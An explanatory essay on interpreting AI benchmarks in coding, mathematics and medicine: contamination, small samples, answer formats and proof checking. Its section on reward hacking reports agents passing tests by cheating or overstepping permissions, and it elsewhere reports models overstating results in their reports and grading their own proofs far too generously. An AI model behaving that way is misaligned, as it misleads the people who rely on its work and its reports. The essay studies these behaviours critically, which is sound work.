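Suppose AI saves 40% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and nothing on the rest. If all the tasks normally take equally long, the average saving is 20%. But if the developer keeps the first half out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do those tasks without AI, the researchers will measure no saving.

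With that warning, METR (2026) estimated that developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR still thinks that AI was probably speeding up developers by late 2025, and that it may have saved much more time on the tasks missing from the trial.

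A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this concern. The estimated speedup was 6% overall but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. If developers can partly predict where AI will help, the tasks they withhold will tend to be the ones that would have shown the largest benefit.

The 19% slowdown is therefore an old result about early-2025 tools, and no equally good measurement has replaced it.

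### Satisfying the marker without doing the task

A model can also pass by exploiting a weakness in how a tester checks its work. Researchers call this reward hacking. The faulty program for the second-largest number was different because it was an honest attempt that happened to pass the tests.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat. It tests 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks, and averages the share of runs in which each model cheated across the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

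Twenty-five scenarios are enough to tell those two models apart but not to rank models with similar cheating rates. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The rate of cheating also depends on what the tester tells the agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six leading models and told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. In the first round, before they had seen any work by other agents, 33% cheated. An agent might take this instruction to mean that only passing matters, but a person who needed working code would probably disagree.

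These percentages cannot simply be subtracted from a benchmark score. SWE-bench hides its tests from the model, which removes one way to cheat, and Gray Swan also counts agents that complete a task by overstepping their permissions. Testers have to check what the agent did on the benchmark itself.

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, and a review of its work shows that it cheated on 20 of the 80. It solved the other 60 honestly. It might have been able to solve some of the 20 without cheating, so the review does not show that it lacked the skill for them. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the agent was not trying to do those 20 tasks, and its passes on them should not count as evidence either way.

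### AI-written code in use

The strongest evidence of real programming skill comes from outside these benchmarks. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company was writing new software for its own use, so Claude could not have been copying answers to a published test.

The figure is a share of the code, not of the work. Engineers still direct Claude and review what it writes, and code can be longer without doing more. Anthropic also sells Claude and benefits from its reputation. But a company could hardly keep adding this much code to its own systems if most of it did not work. The figure is therefore good evidence that Claude can write a great deal of usable code, even if engineers direct and review it.

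Long tasks provide another kind of evidence. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, a model must rebuild an existing program without access to its source code. The model gets the program's documentation and a working copy that it can run on any input. Its version must behave exactly like the original. The programs range from simple tools to programming languages, so the developers can make the tasks much harder without changing the rules.

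Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main developer, said on Epoch AI's podcast that the hardest task models could definitely complete in early experiments was rebuilding a program that converts text in the Markdown format into web pages. The original has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer working without AI would need several weeks to rebuild it, but called this guess extremely speculative.

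The original code is public, so a model may have memorized parts of it in training. Memorization is a less convincing explanation for success here than on SWE-bench Verified, where the original fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. A model that had memorized many pieces of the Markdown program would still have to assemble them into something that worked. A shortcut is also unlikely to produce a program that gives the right output on a wide range of inputs.

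Models had not yet finished the largest tasks, such as Pkl, a programming language from Apple whose original program has roughly 100,000 lines. They made substantial progress on tasks of this size while processing up to about a billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Adamczewski thought they would probably finish if they could use more tokens, though he was very unsure.

Adamczewski also discussed an experiment in which the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had Claude build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. His impression was that Carlini stopped when progress seemed to stall and attempts to make the compiler faster were introducing new bugs. A model can evidently write a large working program and still have trouble improving it.

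MirrorCode specifies exactly what the finished program must do. The model can compare its version with the original at any time and correct any differences it finds. Adamczewski presents the benchmark as a test of whether AI can build any software that people specify precisely enough. Many programmers also have to decide what to build, often for customers who are not sure what they want, and success on MirrorCode is little evidence of that ability.

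### Inventing a training method

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a test in which AI agents had to invent a method for training AI models that would work as well as one human researchers had recently developed. Two of the models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human method.

Both models could run experiments, and they ran thousands of dollars' worth. But GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved only 15% of the improvement that the human method had produced, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score by 20 points, the models' methods would have raised it by 3 points and 0.4 points. The models' written reports also overstated their results.

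This is a single research problem, and most professional programmers would probably fail it too, so the models' failure is poor evidence that they cannot program. But it does count against the assumption that a model that writes code very well can also do the research the code is for.

Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the problem. They had already been exposed to the human method, so even a full solution would not have shown that they could invent it.

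## Mathematics tests

Mathematics answers are easier to mark than computer programs, because the marking program only has to compare a number with the answer key. But the number shows little about how the model found it, and many well-known questions have been online for years, so a model may have seen them in training. Researchers have responded by writing new questions, marking whole proofs and giving models unsolved problems.

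### New problems for an old test

OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021, so later models may well have trained on its questions. To measure how much this had raised their scores, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems as similar to the old ones as possible (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

People wrote the problems without help from AI. Each writer saw three GSM-8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. A second person solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM-8K, since models make more mistakes with bigger numbers.

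Lower scores on the new test would mean little if its problems were harder, so the researchers checked whether they were. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. The new problems were apparently no harder, and perhaps slightly easier.

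The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that gets 80% right, chance alone could produce a gap of about three points between sets of this size, so a small drop in one model is weak evidence of a real difference. But Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, which is hard to explain by chance. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models did about equally well on both tests.

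Even the models with inflated scores could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k but still got more than half of GSM1k right, so it had much of the skill, though less than its GSM8k score suggested.

Memorization explains only part of the gap. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the GSM-8K questions tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large gap gave the questions a fairly low probability, and may have picked up the right chains of reasoning from other training material. One family of models had a few GSM-8K questions in its training data and showed hardly any gap. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore lean towards thinking that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems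 even if it has seen the test.

By June 2024 the best models scored over 95% on GSM-8K, so the test could no longer tell them apart.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant remarks

The problem about Oliver's small kiwis comes from another study of GSM-8K. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 variants that needed the same steps as the originals. For a separate test they added a remark that should not affect the answer, such as the one about the kiwis' size. They tested 25 models, including these five:

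| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data. The results on problems with new names and numbers only weakly support this. Some models lost many points, but GPT-4o lost almost none and Llama 3 gained slightly.

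The score on the original questions is also uncertain, because there were only 100 of them. A model that scores 87% on 100 questions could easily have a true accuracy of 81% or 93%. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, object that the Apple team's statistical test ignores this uncertainty. In an appendix, the Apple researchers concede that their results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, which they do not accept.

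Most of the models did worse on the variants, but this may not be because they had memorised the originals. All the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easier numbers than the variants, nearly every model would score lower on the variants, whether or not it had memorised anything.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the models and found that the variants tend to contain larger numbers than the originals. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and for four of those the change was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for the size of the numbers. When the models could write a Python program to do the arithmetic, large numbers no longer made a significant difference.

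A model that sets up a problem correctly and then multiplies incorrectly has a different weakness from one that copies a remembered solution. Długosz and colleagues think that Phi-2 mostly had trouble with arithmetic, and that only two of the eight models relied purely on learned patterns. However, 100 original questions are too few to reveal a small change, so a change that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

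The irrelevant remarks lowered scores much more, and statistical noise cannot explain a fall from 95% to 63%. But perhaps it was reasonable to use the remarks, since facts in a word problem usually matter. A model might take the five small kiwis as ones that Oliver would not count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 variants. The models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 questions whose remarks it judged truly irrelevant. On these, the models lost at most two points, which could have been chance.

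GPT-5.5 kept a remark that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later month, but rejected one saying that the same bags held 8 kg each last season. Most people would probably ignore the second remark too. GPT-5.5 is itself a language model and might be confused by the same things as the models being tested, so it may have filtered out some of the questions that mislead them. A second AI judge kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the models still showed no significant loss. That makes the result more convincing, but people's answers to the rejected questions would better show whether those questions were ambiguous.

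Ambiguity also doesn't explain everything in the 2024 results. The Apple researchers gave two of the weaker models eight worked examples in which the right solution ignored an irrelevant remark. This should have made the rules clear, but neither model improved. And when a question gave today's prices and added that they had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off the current prices, which is simply wrong. The newer models can evidently ignore a remark that is clearly irrelevant, but it is still unclear whether they are as good as people at recognising that a remark is irrelevant.

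### Marking an answer and marking a proof

All these tests grade only the final number. Suppose a model has to find the sum of the first 50 odd numbers. It may guess the pattern from 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², and correctly answer 50², or 2,500. A proof would also have to show why the pattern continues. Adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, to k² always gives (k + 1)².

A pattern can also fail after holding for many cases. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who had tried only the first forty values might be quite sure, wrongly, that the formula always gives a prime.

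In 2025 models were much better at finding answers than at proving them. They scored close to the maximum on the AIME contest, where answers are just numbers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. They began testing within hours of the problems' release, so the first models they tested could not have trained on them. Each model tried every problem four times. For each problem, two experts with olympiad experience marked the proofs out of 7.

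A version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the contest scored highest, with 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, and seven of the eleven models scored 2 or less. Most of the points came from the two easiest problems. The olympiad is harder than AIME, so stricter marking only partly explains the low scores. But the markers found many solutions that skipped essential steps, called them trivial or assumed that a pattern in small cases would always hold.

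One model, QwQ, worked out that all even numbers satisfied a problem's conditions but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards models for a single boxed answer. If they are right, training for short-answer tests made the model worse at a task that needed a different kind of answer.

The models also nearly always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. AI markers were just as unreliable. When o3-mini marked its own proofs, it gave them an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the experts. A benchmark that relied on o3-mini's marks would have made the model look like a competent olympiad contestant.

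### The olympiads of 2025 and 2026

Petrov and colleagues concluded that models were still far from rigorous reasoning at olympiad level, but newer systems reached it within months. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Dawn reported that the contest's president called the solutions "astonishing in many respects" and said graders found most of them easy to follow. According to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), OpenAI's model also solved five problems, and both companies used general-purpose reasoning models. Five human contestants earned perfect scores.

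A year later, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

Several of the doubts about school word problems do not apply to these results. The olympiad sets new problems each year, so models cannot have memorised the solutions, and a lucky guess at the final answer earns little without a proof.

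Models' olympiad scores may still come from practice on similar material, because decades of old problems and solutions are online. This doesn't weaken the claim that a model can solve olympiad problems, but it matters more for a broader claim about mathematical ability, since every olympiad problem is guaranteed to be solvable by a clever teenager in a few hours.

### FrontierMath's hardest problems

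FrontierMath removes that guarantee. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems in Tier 4, its hardest part, and an expert may need weeks to solve one, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When Epoch AI announced the tier in July 2025, the best system, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.25%, according to Manifold's forecasting question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

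Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. A major update on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If a problem's official answer is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit.

If 42% of the Tier 4 problems were impossible to get right before the update, the 6.25% score at launch would correspond to about 11% of the remaining problems (6.25 / 0.58), and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to about 66%. The share for Tier 4 may differ, since Epoch AI's figure covers the whole benchmark. Some of the jump between March and September probably came from correcting the test, but most of the rise since July 2025 did not.

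Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private to prevent contamination. Of the 43 that remain in Tier 4, it has published two and tests models on the other 41, so a score of 97.6% means 40 right answers. The models may search the web during the test because they cannot find the questions there.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark, however, and according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns most of the original questions and can see their solutions. For Tier 4, it had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20.

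The withheld problems provide a control. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers in training, they should do better on the problems that the company could see. GPT-5.4 Pro instead did worse on those, solving 7 of the 28 visible problems and 11 of the 20 withheld ones, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the easier tiers, it did somewhat better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results show no sign of a leak but cannot rule out a small one.

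A leak could explain much less of GPT-6 Astra's score, because a leak can raise the score only on the problems that leaked. The update reduced the number of private problems by seven. If all seven were withheld problems, and Epoch AI has neither replaced problems nor shared more of them, 13 withheld problems remain. GPT-6 Astra made only one mistake on the whole tier, so it must have solved at least 12 of those 13.

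GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work, according to *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026). The title is misleading, because the problem's author already knew the answer. Mathematicians look things up too, so the search counts as part of research, but it makes the success weaker evidence that the model could have found the whole argument itself.

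Like school tests, FrontierMath also marks only the final answer, so a model may get credit for a correct number that it reached through an argument no mathematician would accept.

### Problems with no answer to remember

Open problems rule out memorised answers, and a shortcut in the wording is no help in writing a proof.

Mitchell discussed the unit distance problem with Quanta Magazine. Erdős wanted to know how fast the largest possible number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart grows as the number of points increases. Three points can form a triangle with sides one unit long, which gives three pairs. Adding a fourth point to make a second such triangle gives five. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades before an AI system solved it in 2026.

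In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled a far more famous question, the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and leading mathematicians had tried to prove it for 167 years. The hypothesis states where a certain function equals zero, and it describes how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Computers had confirmed it for trillions of zeros, but that many examples are still not a proof, as the formula n² + n + 41 shows on a small scale.

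Marking such a proof is harder than marking an olympiad solution, because there is no model solution to compare it with, and a human reader may overlook a gap in a long argument. Proof assistants such as Lean prevent this. The author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program checks that each one follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The program rejects a proof with a missing step, even if the author calls the step trivial, as the models in *Proof or Bluff?* did. Once the proof passes, people only need to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

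### How often the systems succeed

Solving an open problem is excellent evidence that a model did not memorise the answer. It is poor evidence that the model is reliable, because companies announce the problem their model solved and may not mention the ones it failed to solve.

Suppose a system has one chance in a thousand of producing a correct proof each time it tries a problem. It has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 independent attempts. If Lean checks the attempts, the system can pick out the correct proof, so it can solve the problem despite a very low success rate. Without such a check, somebody would have to read thousands of wrong proofs.

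Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about a program from the 1970s that looked for new ideas in mathematics by combining old ones. It produced hundreds, mostly junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She doesn't know how much of this goes on in current systems, which work on a far larger scale.

Measuring the success rate requires choosing the problems in advance and counting the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, did this with 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them for interest and difficulty from 652 open problems on a website. Five AI systems each had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem.

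GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), after solving 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4.

GPT-6 Astra's low score shows that a nearly perfect score on research-level problems with known answers is a poor guide to how many open problems a model can solve. It does not show that the model is bad at mathematics. Most mathematicians would solve none of the 68, and two solutions to open problems for about $20,000 would be an extraordinary result for a person. The selection also puts the models at a disadvantage, since any Erdős problem that AI had solved before August was no longer on the list. A larger budget might have produced more solutions.

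### What people contributed

"Solved with AI" can describe very different amounts of human work. A mathematician may type in the problem and receive a proof, or may spend weeks suggesting approaches, rejecting bad ones and repairing gaps. In the second case, some of the skill is the mathematician's, so even a correct proof doesn't show what the model can do alone. *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids this problem by making the models work without help.

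Many mathematicians use language models as assistants. A group of leading mathematicians set up First Proof to test the models on research mathematics, partly in response to AI companies' fixation on such tests. Scientific American's report on the project's first official round of results describes the models as useful but "deeply flawed" assistants. An assistant that is often wrong can still be useful if the person using it can recognise the mistakes.

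People also still choose most of the problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems that working mathematicians proposed and an editorial board reviewed. Every problem must have a solution that a computer can check. Greg Burnham, who reviews the proposals, said on Epoch AI's podcast that he does not think AI systems are very good at finding problems that meet these requirements. He also called the requirements "somewhat unnatural", so his view is only weak evidence about whether AI can ask good mathematical questions in general.

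The need for a checkable solution also narrows what the tests cover. A new definition that unifies ten old theorems can be worth more than another theorem, but no program can check whether a definition is illuminating. Steven Strogatz calls this the difference between problem-solving and theory-building. In the July 2026 interview he raised the possibility that AI is very good at proving theorems and not yet so good at inventing concepts. Solved problems are little evidence of whether AI can invent concepts, although a proof may introduce new ones.

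Mitchell doubts that success in pure mathematics will carry over to other fields. She compares it with the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which did not necessarily lead to anything outside chess. Even in physics, she says, many questions are not well formulated and cannot be settled by anything like a proof. She does not think solving all of Erdős's problems would mean "that the average person has to fear for their job". The comparison probably understates what has changed, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while the language models that do mathematics can also write programs. But it is still a fair reason not to treat a proof as evidence of skill in work where answers are harder to check.

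### Solving and understanding

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

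Solving famous problems used to be a good proxy for advancing mathematical understanding, because the two usually went together. Mathematicians who tried to prove Fermat's last theorem, for instance, developed ideas that became important throughout number theory and are more valuable than the theorem itself. If a system can prove a theorem without anyone learning much from the proof, the number of solved problems can rise without much gain in understanding.

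Epoch AI takes a more favourable view of solved problems. It chose its unsolved problems because mathematicians care about the answers, so it treats AI progress on them as an advance in human mathematical knowledge. That is reasonable if knowledge means knowing which statements are true. The physicist Janna Levin, who presents the Quanta Magazine podcast with Strogatz, suggested a stricter standard a few weeks before the declaration. She compared AI with a supercomputer that finds an answer but presents it as a string of symbols, and said such a result doesn't count as a discovery until somebody puts it in a form people can understand.

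Levin thinks mathematicians would still have to explain a proof after a machine had found it, so a difficult proof could lead to new understanding instead of replacing it. Mitchell is less sure that everyone wants that understanding. At a conference on AI in science, she asked a panel whether AI would contribute to human understanding of the world, and the reply was, "Why should we care about that?"

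The medallists' objection concerns the purpose of mathematics and does not weaken the evidence that AI can solve hard problems. A company can cite its model's proofs to show that the model can prove difficult theorems, but to claim that the model can do what mathematicians do, it also needs evidence that the model can find questions worth asking and help people understand the answers.

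## Medical tests

Medical benchmarks use questions whose answers experts have agreed on, because no program can check a diagnosis the way Lean checks a proof. The best-known source of these questions is the exam doctors in the United States must pass to get a licence.

### What the licensing exam asks

MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, takes its questions from medical licensing exams. Its American part has 12,723 questions, each with four options, and most describe a patient in a short paragraph. The American licensing exam has three parts, the first two of which are multiple-choice, and people need about 60% to pass.

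The earlier question about the man with crushing chest pain follows this pattern. It gives the candidate the electrocardiogram result, but in a hospital someone would first have to suspect a heart problem, record the electrocardiogram and interpret it.

Exams also leave out much of what real conversations and records contain. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 20% of the words in a medical conversation to be medically significant, whereas MedQA contains only medically relevant sentences. They also cite a study in which abbreviations made up 19% of the words in a collection of electronic notes. In *MedFuzz*, Microsoft Research accepts that a question must simplify a case to have one correct answer, but doubts whether a model that handles the simplified case can also handle the full one.

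Medical students need good evaluations from the clinic as well as exam passes, as Lee, Cheatham and Chen discuss in *Navigating medical education in the era of generative AI*. By the time students qualify, experienced doctors have watched them question and examine patients and decide what to do. A model that takes the exam has no such record. Its pass is also weaker evidence of skill, because a model can memorise far more old questions than a person can.

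Morgan Cheatham, now a doctor in training, helped write the first paper showing that ChatGPT could pass the exam. He calls it the best paper he has worked on by citations, and also the worst, because the field then spent six months treating the exam as the right benchmark. Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, had early access to GPT-4 and first tried it on the first part of the exam, which he says he now feels silly about.

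Neither of them doubts the scores. GPT-4 answered more than 90% of licensing-exam questions correctly, and Cheatham found ChatGPT helpful for explaining difficult concepts while he studied for the exam. That is only one student's impression, but a system with no usable medical knowledge would have explained those concepts poorly.

### Removing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how models perform when the familiar answer is missing. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the changed questions and confirmed that the replacement was correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

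| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The third row gives ranges because the article's text and its table disagree about how much each of those three models lost.

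Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. They take the drops in scores as a sign that the models rely on familiar answer patterns. Bedi had reason to suspect this because, in an earlier set of 35 medical benchmarks, most models had struggled with administrative work and with helping doctors make decisions, as Bedi explained in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*.

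A doctor might object that the new version is simply harder. A candidate can answer the original question by picking the best of four options, but has to be sure that the other three are all wrong before choosing "None of the other answers". If a good doctor correctly rejects each wrong option 90% of the time, independently of the others, they will reject all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). Somebody who reasoned about medicine on both versions could therefore score about 20 points lower on the new one.

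Exam questions also tend to ask for the most appropriate step, so if the best option is removed, a sensible candidate may choose the second best. The clinician's check dealt with questions in which another option had become defensible, but it doesn't show how many doctors would have chosen "None of the other answers". Unlike Lewis and Mitchell, who tested people on their altered alphabets, Bedi and colleagues didn't give the questions to a group of people, so nobody knows how much of the fall comes from the format.

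The differences between the models are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek-R1 and one of the three models in the third row each got 63 of the original questions right. On the changed questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and the other model got 40. Both faced the same extra difficulty, and their equal scores on the original test were no sign that they would handle it so differently.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, whose accuracy fell the least, are both reasoning models. They may have worked through the medicine more carefully, or just been more likely to reject every option. A tester could find out by asking the questions without options. If a model that missed the changed question then recommends reassurance, it can produce the right answer and had trouble with the format.

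PsyPost's headline is too harsh a description of a model that still scored 84%. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop in score runs from about 3 to 19 points. Newer models have since replaced all six models.

### What the wrong options give away

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft tested the effect of changing the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. They used 175 questions about medical images from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with five options. Clinicians had agreed that the questions required the images, yet GPT-5 got 38% right from the text alone, almost twice the 20% expected from guessing.

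To see where the extra points came from, the researchers replaced the four wrong options with answers from other questions. GPT-5's text-only score fell to 20%, the score expected from guessing. The text of such a question may be little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so GPT-5 must have been getting information from the original options. Perhaps it recognised a set of five options that it had seen together online. Or it may have been able to infer the answer from the options alone, for example if four were variations on the fifth. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

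When GPT-5 also had the images, the same replacement raised its score from 66% to 91%. A skin disease is easy to rule out if the picture shows a lung. The model was no better at medicine, so a multiple-choice score evidently depends heavily on how plausible the wrong options are.

Shuffling the answer options mattered less. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 38% to 32%, a loss of ten questions out of 175 that could easily be chance, and the score of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, didn't change. With the images, GPT-5 did slightly better after the shuffle. Gu and colleagues treat these results as evidence of brittleness, but GPT-5's result with the images suggests that the order of the options has little effect on a good model that has all the information it needs.

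They also asked clinicians to rate what six medical benchmarks require. The clinicians rated the *New England Journal* questions high on both reasoning and the use of images. Questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal, required a good deal of reasoning, but people could answer most of them from the text alone. PMC-VQA depended on images and required little inference. GPT-5 nevertheless scored 81% on the *New England Journal* questions and only 59% on PMC-VQA. Someone who treated both scores as measures of "medical ability" would draw quite different conclusions from each.

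Gu and colleagues found that newer models still tended to do better than older ones on these tests, though the gap was smaller than in the ordinary scores.

### Newer models and other formats

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 public medical benchmarks. It reports that the leading models have largely mastered the older benchmarks, which mainly test recall of medical facts. MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, was still hard. The models averaged 24% on it, compared with 78% on the older MedQA. Both averages include some very small models, so they understate how well the best models did.

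Models also lost marks for formatting on medical tests. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when told to give a short answer, so Warner and colleagues wrote a marking program that accepts an option's letter, its text or both. They also found that the order of the options affected some models' answers, especially for smaller models and Grok 4.

The format affected the ranking too. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the 19 benchmarks with answers that a program can check, but eighth of twelve models on open-ended tasks, such as answering a patient's question in full. Other language models marked the open-ended answers. One of the regular markers was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which may have helped the two OpenAI models that came top. Even so, a hospital that chose a model by its multiple-choice score might not get the one that writes the best answers.

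Recent models can also change a correct judgement when a written case becomes messier. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max on altered cases. In five of 40 cases with contradictory information, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement while the other three models stayed correct. All four were equally good at recognising which problems were urgent, and the alterations changed only about 5% of those answers. Five cases are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that a single robustness score would hide as much detail as a single accuracy score.

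### Cases the model may have read

Published hospital cases look more like a doctor's work than exam questions do. The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly prints difficult ones, in which an expert tries to diagnose a patient from the facts provided. Topol described a new Google experiment with more than 300 of these cases in a conversation recorded for his podcast *Ground Truths* on 4 December 2023. He said a language model had produced better lists of possible diagnoses than 20 hospital physicians with about nine years of experience.

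Topol asked his guest, Geoffrey Hinton, whether the model might have done so well because some of the cases were in its training data. Hinton replied, "That is always a big worry." He then described work by the Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora, which he thought avoided the problem, at least for showing that models can be creative. In this work, a model has to combine several unusual requirements in one piece of writing. Hinton had asked a model to compare two Toronto newspapers in three or four sentences, using sarcasm, empathy, a metaphor and a red herring, and he thought the result was brilliant.

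Probably nobody has published that comparison before, so the example is good evidence that a model can do more than repeat its training data. But it doesn't answer Topol's question, because a model that can write something new about newspapers may still have memorized the diagnosis in a famous case. The direct test would use cases that first appeared after the model's training ended.

Hinton also recalled that the physicians improved by about 15% when they used the model, compared with 8% when they used Google and the medical literature. This suggests that the model was useful, but if it memorized the published diagnoses, the physicians who consulted it would have benefited from that too.

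### When members of the public use a model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used ten newly written scenarios to avoid relying on published cases. Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The cases ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Each description included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history.

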